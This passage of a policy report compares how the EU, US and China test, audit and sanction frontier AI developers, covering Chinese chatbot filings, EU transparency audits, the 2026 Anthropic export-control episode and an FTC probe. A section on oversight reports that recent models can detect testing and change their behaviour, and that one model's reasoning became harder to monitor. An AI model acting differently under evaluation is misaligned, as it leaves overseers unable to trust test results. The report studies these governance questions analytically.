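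Officials also had to rely largely on the companies' own tests, because the order did not set up an inspection programme under the Defense Production Act.

The AI Safety Institute carried out the US government's testing. Robusto points out that the Commerce Department had created the institute under powers it already held, not under the order. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, then published their findings. The public could read a government's own measurements of a frontier model, which is rare, but only because both companies had agreed to the tests.

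In September 2025 the institute's successor published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's agreement, because the models' weights are public and anyone can download and test them. Most American frontier models are closed, so officials still need the developer's cooperation to test them before release. Under Trump's order of June 2026, officials may well learn more than the institute did in 2024, but the public will probably learn less because the tests of cyber capabilities are classified.

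### Filing a chatbot in China

A Chinese company that wants to offer the public a chatbot may need two filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, give the example of a product with a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. The company files the search and ranking algorithms with the central office of the CAC and the generative part with the CAC's provincial office. The filing for the generative part usually goes like this:

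1. The company tests its training data and its model against a national standard, or hires someone to do it, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office, together with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling data and its agreement with users.
3. The provincial office reviews the papers and tries out the service through a test account.
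4. The central CAC carries out its own review.
5. If the service passes, the CAC gives it a filing number and lists it in a public notice.

The standard is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* of February 2024, which Morrison Foerster classes as a non-mandatory technical standard. The new standard is also formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge filings, so companies have good reason to follow it.

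The standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, and the leaking of trade secrets. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. Without the last group, a chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss anything related to politics.

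Testers draw a sample from each bank. Suppose an invented chatbot gets these results:

| Test | Sample | Standard | Chatbot's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives acceptable answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90%, or 900 | 930 (93%) | Pass |
| Refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95%, or 285 | 288 (96%) | Pass |
| Refuses questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5%, or 15 | 21 (7%) | Fail |

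The chatbot fails because it refuses six harmless questions too many. Its developer could loosen the filter, but then the chatbot might answer some questions it is supposed to refuse, and only three more of those answers are allowed.

The result also depends partly on luck. A chatbot that refuses 94% of forbidden questions in the long run should fail, but it would pass more than a quarter of tests that use a sample of 300. A larger problem is that the company writes the question bank itself and can train the model on it, so the provincial office's own trial of the service is an important check.

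The training data has to pass as well. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

These tests cover only the content that a chatbot produces or learns from. None measures how well a model can break into a network, so a model with dangerous hacking skills could pass as long as it gave acceptable answers. China's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Security Governance 3.0*, from September 2026, covers a broader set of risks, but according to Morrison Foerster it only recommends measures against them.

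The number of generative AI services filed in China has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 at the end of 2025. It reached 796 by the end of February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). By 31 October the Cyberspace Administration of China had counted 1,245, which is about 56 new services a month since March. Officials in Beijing said in February that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). At this pace, the procedure looks more like a routine licence than a deep investigation of each model.

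The state learns a great deal from the two filings, and the public much less. Yin and colleagues list eight subjects on which a developer must disclose the core facts to the state, including its risk management, data protection, technical documentation, human oversight and content moderation. For the public, the CAC publishes the list of services, and an app must show which filed model it uses, with the filing number, in a prominent place or on its product page. A user can check that a chatbot has passed, but not how narrowly it passed or which questions it had to refuse. Citizens would learn as much about their government as about the company from those questions, because they show which subjects officials want chatbots to avoid.

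### What outside auditors found

Researchers who don't work for a government can audit only what developers publish. In the EU, the summary of training data is the easiest document to audit. Blankvoort and colleagues split the Commission's template for this summary into 242 checks, such as whether the provider's name and contact details are there. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted the scores by importance, and calculated one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people such as copyright holders.

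A search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although the duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025. It did find four from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft. The best summary, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. To the form's question about the use of public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. But Microsoft had released Phi-4 before the duty began, so it didn't yet have to publish a summary for that model.

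The situation improved once the AI Office could enforce the rule. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that applies the same method, had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It listed another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it had found none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of those summaries may exist somewhere, since there is no central place to publish them. These are some of the grades:

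| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

None of the graded summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI did better than C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the grading method treats optional parts of the form as compulsory. A company can also earn a high grade without telling the public much. Bria, an image company, did well partly because it trains only on licensed data, for which the form requires relatively little information. Still, small projects with far fewer lawyers filled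 in the same form much better than the largest developers did, so the form can't be the main obstacle.

Signing the Code hasn't made companies noticeably more open. *MÖVE* compared what developers had disclosed about 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories' average score was 27.6, against 26.3 for the rest. They were clearly ahead only on disclosing how people may use and deploy a model (63% against 47%). They scored lower on training data (45% against 51%) and on computing and energy (6% against 17%).

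The likely explanation is that more of the non-signatories publish their models' weights, which more or less forces them to describe how the models work. Most of the documentation under the Code goes to the AI Office, so signatories could be telling officials far more than they tell the public, and this comparison wouldn't capture that. The comparison does show that the public shouldn't expect to learn much about a developer just because it has signed the Code.

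The published safety frameworks are closer to what voters would need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework in the group on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could do much better by copying the others.

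The low scores come largely from vague wording. In many frameworks, a company promises that it "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", which makes it almost impossible to show that the company has broken its promise. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification.

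The scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. They also cover only documents, so a company with a weak framework may still be careful in practice, but an outsider has only the document to go on. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may do more to help companies improve their own risk management than to help others hold them to account.

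Better-written disclosures would still leave out the reasons for developers' choices. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that transparency rules won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems stay hidden. For example, a list of scraped websites doesn't show why the developer kept one site and dropped another, and the public has no way to ask.

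### Who decides what counts as safe

A regulator can read every document and still judge a company by the company's own definition of safety. Under the Code, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and justifies its choice to the AI Office. Martino Lena argues that this hides value judgements in what look like technical reports, and gives examples from 2026.

When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so the testers couldn't tell whether it would have succeeded. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails at 40 and refuses 20. It scores 60% under OpenAI's rule, but would score 40% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's rule is more cautious because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss it. But a company could count refusals as failures instead, and a reader who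 saw only the final score wouldn't know.

OpenAI also reported that the same model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment as the safeguard. Better tests could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but they could not settle whether the public should accept that. In another of Martino Lena's examples, Anthropic decided for itself to withhold Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It also decided for itself to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a commitment its chief executive made a few days later.

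Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Each company would record what it chose at every point and why. The Office could then compare companies and question the ones that stood out. This would improve on frameworks full of the phrase "as appropriate", and officials could start now, since all the examples come from public documents.

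It would leave the decision with the company, though. Martino Lena thinks that asking regulators for fixed safety standards is too optimistic, given how fast the technology moves. That is a fair point about detailed test methods, which can go out of date within months, but it is less convincing about how much risk a company may impose on other people. Elected governments already set limits on that risk for dams, medicines and nuclear power stations, and they don't change those limits with every new design. If no public body sets a limit for AI, the AI Office can find out that a developer broke its own rules, but it will struggle to object when those rules are too weak.

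China's filing test avoids this problem because a national standard sets the pass marks, so companies can't lower them. But the state decides what counts as safe, and that largely means what is politically acceptable. A public definition of safety is therefore democratic only if the public has some control over the body that writes it.

### Overseers who are less capable than the system

All of these checks depend on people being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this gets harder as models become more capable than the people who oversee them.

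Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does no better than untrained volunteers, and outsiders can't examine it because the company that makes it treats its method as a trade secret. A court or legislature could end that secrecy by ordering disclosure. Recent frontier models, however, can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve this, because the evidence has become unreliable.

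The objection applies most strongly to reassuring test results. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know that it can, even if they are less skilled at hacking than the model. If it fails, they can't be sure whether it lacked the ability, was given poor tools, or held back. A regulator should therefore treat good evidence of danger as close to conclusive, but investigate further when a result is reassuring.

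Officials can also hold a company accountable without understanding everything about its model, because accountability concerns the company's conduct, which is much easier to examine than a network of a trillion parameters. They can establish whether managers saw a worrying result, how long the testers had, and who approved the release. Similarly, a parliament can question a hospital's managers about a failed operation even if none of its members could perform surgery. It would need surgeons to advise it, however, and in AI the companies under investigation employ many of the people best suited to advise officials and own many of the tools needed.

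Rost applied six criteria to six existing arrangements, from sentencing software to the voluntary promises of frontier developers. Legitimacy and people's power to contest decisions that affect them came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system or keep an institution working under stress. Rost presents this as a hypothesis, since one person did all the ratings and the arrangements for the most capable systems may also be badly designed. Voluntary promises, for example, are weak because companies wrote them that way. Medical devices support the more hopeful explanation, that better design would help. Rost rates American regulation of AI devices as strong on accountability, with evidence before approval, records of failures afterwards and the power to order recalls. Most of those devices are still simple enough for their reviewers to assess, so it is unclear how well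 the same methods would work on a frontier model.

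## Imposing sanctions

Officials need a way to make a developer act if they conclude that it tested its model badly or understated the model's dangers. The European Commission can fine a developer and ask it to withdraw a model. The US government has already forced one developer to take two models offline, and Chinese regulators can stop a service from launching.

### The steps under the AI Act

The AI Office prefers to start by talking. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool. If these don't resolve its concerns, it can demand information or evaluate the model, and then move to the steps that Christoph describes:

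1. **Structured dialogue.** The Office discusses the problem with the developer, including how the developer tests the model and limits its risks.
2. **Binding commitments.** If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and take no further action. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which lets companies settle without a finding that they broke the law.
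3. **Required measures.** The Commission asks the developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk.
4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The Commission asks the developer to limit access to the model or take it off the EU market.
5. **Fines.** The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or doesn't do what it asked.

If a model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital networks, its developer could promise to offer the hacking functions only to vetted security firms, and the Commission could make that promise binding. This would probably protect hospitals sooner than a long investigation. But the Commission might accept a vague promise because it wants to close the case, and Christoph warns that other developers would notice.

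The Commission doesn't have to take every step in order, and it can use fines to enforce all the others. A developer that refuses to withdraw a model risks a fine, but the Act doesn't automatically remove the model from the market. *Article 101* also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until a company complies, but it doesn't set an amount for them.

### How large the fines can be

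The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing to provide information or falsifying it, ignoring a requested measure, and denying access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

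| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | 3% |

The fixed maximum of €15 million applies only to developers with annual turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is higher. The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for the smallest developers, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. For a larger company, the maximum equals about eleven days' revenue.

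A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if the expected fine exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion that sees a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is €30 million. Skipping a month of safety tests would then pay off if the earlier release brought in more than €30 million in extra profit, which is quite possible for a company of that size.

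Fast growth weakens the fine further. If the same company's turnover triples to €30 billion in a year, a fine based on the previous year's turnover can't exceed 1% of its current turnover.

Losing access to the EU market could cost the company more than the fine. If it earns a fifth of its €10 billion there, withdrawing all its models would cost it more revenue than the maximum fine after about 55 days. Withdrawing one model would cost less, because some customers would switch to the company's other models. A public finding against the company could also drive away business customers. But the Commission has to be willing to use its powers, and in December 2026, only four months after enforcement began, there is little evidence of how it will use them.

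### What the Digital Services Act suggests

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest precedent. It requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission enforces it against them directly. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, puts the DSA's maximum fine at 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage. The Commission can also charge up to 5% of daily turnover for continued non-compliance.

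The duties began for the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but took until December 2025 to fine it €120 million. It then fined two shopping platforms, Temu (€200 million in May 2026) and AliExpress (€550 million in July). If the AI Office took as long to issue its first fine, it would do so in December 2028. By then, most developers would have replaced the models they sell today several times.

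The AliExpress decision is a useful guide because it punished poor risk management. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company failed to check whether it had enough staff to review suspect listings and relied on a single measure that made its moderation look better than it was. The Commission's own tests showed that the platform was promoting illegal products to shoppers before removing them. A frontier developer could make similar mistakes by understaffing its safety team or choosing a test that its model passes easily. To prove this, though, the AI Office would need to run tests that are much harder than checking a website for illegal products.

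The €550 million fine was the largest under the DSA until then, but it was less than half a percent of the roughly $137 billion in revenue that AliExpress's parent, Alibaba, reported for the year to March 2025. The Commission therefore stayed far below the maximum fine. It may have had good reasons, since courts can reduce a disproportionate fine and large companies readily go to court. Amazon and Zalando, for instance, challenged the Commission's decision to put them under the DSA's strictest rules, lost, and appealed.

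The fines may still have changed behaviour. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that Temu promised stronger action and the Commission accepted its plan in October, five months after the fine. This is better evidence that a fine can make a company correct a problem than that the threat of a fine prevents one. Correction may be enough for a shop, which can remove a dangerous toy from sale, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

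OpenAI is now subject to both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, so OpenAI must have the service independently audited and could face the DSA's higher fines. But the DSA covers the service, so it would not apply to an unreleased model.

### How little the 2023 order could punish

Biden's order had no penalties of its own. Under the Defense Production Act, a developer that wilfully refused to report would have faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $10,000 about every half a minute, so the prison term was the main deterrent. It would have applied to individuals, and prosecutors would have had to prove that they acted wilfully. Lying in a report is a more serious crime, punishable by up to five years in prison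 under a general federal law on false statements.

All of these penalties were for failing to report or reporting dishonestly. A company could have reported truthfully that its model helped novices make a biological weapon, then released the model without breaking the order. The government would have needed another law to stop the release.

### Two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Trump administration's Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

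According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models.

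The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The government published no findings, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had prevented serious attacks or overreacted.

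On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, but he didn't set out a standard that the next developer could follow.

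### Whether using a model is an export

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without a published proposal or a chance to comment. The department had often used them to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

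Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban, which also shut out users in Canada.

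It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives only answers and the weights stay on the company's servers. The department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

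The government's best argument is that a foreign user can extract something valuable from a model's answers alone. Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. The government could also point to distillation, in which a foreign developer trains its own model on another model's answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude a program's machine-readable code, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it. If the possibility of recovering source code isn't enough to trigger controls, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would be.

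No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A longer case would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Challengers have to rely on narrower arguments, such as that officials exceeded their powers. Anyone who wilfully breaks export controls also risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, which gives companies a strong reason to comply before challenging the controls.

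The government's internal review was also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Members of Congress could question him in public, which is a form of accountability, but they did so after the controls had ended and still didn't learn what the evaluation had found.

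### The restriction on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready for release when the government took Anthropic's models offline. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, the request was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

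OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI believed the model was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and it objected to making government approval "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this clearance as evidence that releases now need government approval.

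Because the administration only made a request, it didn't have to cite any legal power, and OpenAI had no order to appeal. A company can choose to cooperate, and OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain when he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

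### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, offers a more conventional route. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms that it opened a probe into AI companies in summer 2026. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. These included requests for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

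The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. If a company advertised safeguards it knew were weak, that could be deception. A company that advertised a dangerous model honestly would be harder to punish, because the FTC would have to show that the company's conduct was unfair and caused substantial injury to consumers.

For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually can't impose a fine. Instead, it obtains an order that can bind the company for 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek penalties, such as the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay in 2019 for violating a privacy order. Anthropic has warned investors that the current investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

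This process protects companies more than a private letter does, because they can challenge a demand and the FTC needs a court to enforce it. But the FTC's chairman also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic, which had already been fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", has told investors it expects to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. The 50-page demand could be the start of either a fair investigation or a political one, so the public will have to judge largely by the evidence the FTC publishes.

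### Penalties and campaigns in China

China's Interim Measures contain almost no penalties of their own. They refer regulators to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The April 2023 draft would have allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version dropped them.

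The laws behind the measures allow heavier penalties. Since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan, a little over €1 million, for failing to stop banned content when the consequences are especially serious. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about 4.6% of its 2021 revenue, mainly for mishandling personal data. The CAC had ordered app stores to remove Didi's app a year earlier, and it didn't return until January 2023. The CAC also accused Didi of endangering national security but withheld the details, much as the Commerce Department later did with Anthropic.

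The Cyberspace Administration of China's power to refuse a filing probably matters more to a frontier developer than any fine. Without a completed filing, a company can't legally offer its chatbot to the Chinese public, even if the chatbot hasn't harmed anyone. The agency lists only the services that pass, so outsiders can't count the refusals or see the reasons for them.

App stores help to enforce this. Around 1 August 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it had reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. Its targets included unregistered services, tools that create fake nude pictures, and apps that clone people's voices or faces without permission.

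Local offices also punish individual services. In 2024, an office in Chongqing suspended an AI writing tool for 15 days because it had generated banned information. Some of this enforcement protects people from real harm, such as colleagues making fake nude pictures of them. But the known cases are mostly about content, personal data and missing paperwork, and they don't show the CAC punishing a developer because its model was too good at hacking.

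Companies have the formal right to ask for a hearing before a large fine, request an administrative review and sue. However, the courts answer to the same ruling party as the CAC, and a developer that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot has a good reason not to sue it.

### Strength, predictability and appeal

| Sanction | Strength | Predictability | Chance to appeal | Conduct it targets |
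|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act fines and withdrawal | Up to 3% of turnover; loss of the EU market | Fairly high: published duties, a ceiling and factors for setting the fine | Hearing before a fine; EU court can cancel, cut or raise it | Poor risk management, missing documents, refusal to cooperate |
| 2023 order | $10,000 and a year in prison | High for reporting | Criminal trial | Failure to report |
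| US export controls | Immediate loss of access for users | Low: private letter, no published test | Narrow review in court | Hacking capability and weak safeguards |
| FTC action | Long-term order; large fines for breaking it | Moderate: broad standard, many past cases | Courts | Deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers |
| Chinese penalties and filing refusals | Fines, suspension or no launch | High for routine content tests, low in political cases | Formal rights, weak in practice | Mostly content, data and unregistered services |

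The American export controls were the strongest and fastest sanction that any of the three governments had used on a frontier developer by the summer of 2026. Anthropic lost access to its market within hours, while the Commission needed more than two years to fine X. If a model really is helping people hack into hospitals, hours matter, and a procedure designed for online shops is too slow.

But companies also learn from a sanction whom they have to satisfy. If there is a published standard, a developer can spend its money on meeting it, and anyone can check whether officials applied it equally. Without one, it makes more sense for the developer to spend the money on building a good relationship with the officials who decide. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. OpenAI later got a gentler restriction,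 perhaps because it had cooperated earlier, its model was less dangerous, or officials liked the company better. Voters can't reward or punish the government for that decision if they can't tell which explanation is true. The sanction then makes the developer accountable to officials who are hardly accountable to anyone for how they use it.

Officials could publish the standard they apply while keeping jailbreaks and test details secret. Rasser proposes a law with graduated remedies, from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. Officials would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim before imposing a temporary restriction, and 30 days to get independent confirmation and give written reasons. Courts could review the restriction, and it would lapse if the government missed its deadline.

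## Giving the public a say and making regulators answer

The fifth of the six questions was whether the public can change the rule and question the regulator. A European who thinks the AI Office is too lenient with OpenAI needs some way to act on that opinion, as does an American who thinks the government was too hard on Anthropic. Whether they have one depends partly on how each rule was made, because the people who shaped it the first time are well placed to shape it again.

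### How duties for frontier models entered the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no duties for general-purpose models. The national governments took up the subject first, but their joint position of December 2022 left the details for the Commission to settle later. The text that the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, went much further. It would have required developers of "foundation models" to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register their models in a public EU database.

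In November 2023, a few weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France was considering the interests of Mistral, and Germany those of Aleph Alpha, another start-up that trained large models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

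The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties and largely got them. In return, the strictest duties apply only to the most capable models, and open-source developers got exemptions. The Act also keeps a version of the three governments' idea by leaving much of the detail to a code of practice. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

Companies had much better access to the Commission than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, later obtained by *Time* magazine, OpenAI had argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. As OpenAI wanted, the final Act doesn't treat general-purpose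 models as high-risk by default. But plenty of people with no stake in OpenAI also thought the high-risk category was a poor fit for such models, so this doesn't prove that the lobbying worked.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Parliament had no vote on the Code of Practice. The AI Office organised the work, and thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Almost a thousand people and organisations signed up to take part. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission and a board of national officials then approved it.

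The Code had a thousand participants, too many for all of them to negotiate the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl found in April 2025 that model developers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Most other participants could submit written comments, but in the large meetings they mainly typed questions into an app and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The US government wrote to the Commission that month to object to the Code.

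There was a reasonable case for the separate workshops, because only a developer can tell the chairs whether a test is feasible two weeks before a release. But a developer can also say a test isn't feasible when it is merely expensive, and no children's charity or hospital association was at those workshops to object.

Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, but the third draft moved it to an optional list. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest at the handling of risks to information. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that the code was narrowing a law that elected bodies had passed. The final version partly reversed the third draft's change. Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination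 isn't one of the four risks that every framework must cover.

Members of the Parliament could write a letter, as anyone could, and it may have helped. But they couldn't amend the Code, which developers follow day to day.

### An order without a vote

The 2023 order involved no vote and no public draft. Biden's officials had been talking to the companies for months, and in July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The order turned part of what they had promised into a duty to report.

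In spring 2023 a Commerce Department agency asked the public how to make AI systems accountable and received more than 1,400 replies, but nobody outside the government could comment on the executive order itself. The Senate's main effort that autumn, a series of closed-door forums with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others, did not lead to a law.

The public could comment once agencies began to carry out the order. In early 2024 the Commerce Department asked whether the government should restrict models whose weights anyone can download. It published the 332 replies, and in July it recommended monitoring these models but not restricting them for now. Anyone who disagreed could read the evidence and reasoning. The department also gave people 30 days to comment on its more important proposal, that frontier developers file quarterly reports.

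Biden's reliance on executive action may have made legislation less likely. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, argues that the order used up time and political capital that could have gone into passing a law and gave Congress "cover to do nothing". This effect is hard to measure, but Congress still hasn't acted almost two years after Trump revoked the order.

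### How China's draft became softer

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft on 11 April 2023, the day Alibaba unveiled its first chatbot, and took comments until 10 May. The final text differs from the draft on almost every point that mattered to a developer:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Article 2: developing or using generative AI to serve the public in mainland China | Article 2: the same public services, with an exemption for organisations that don't offer them |
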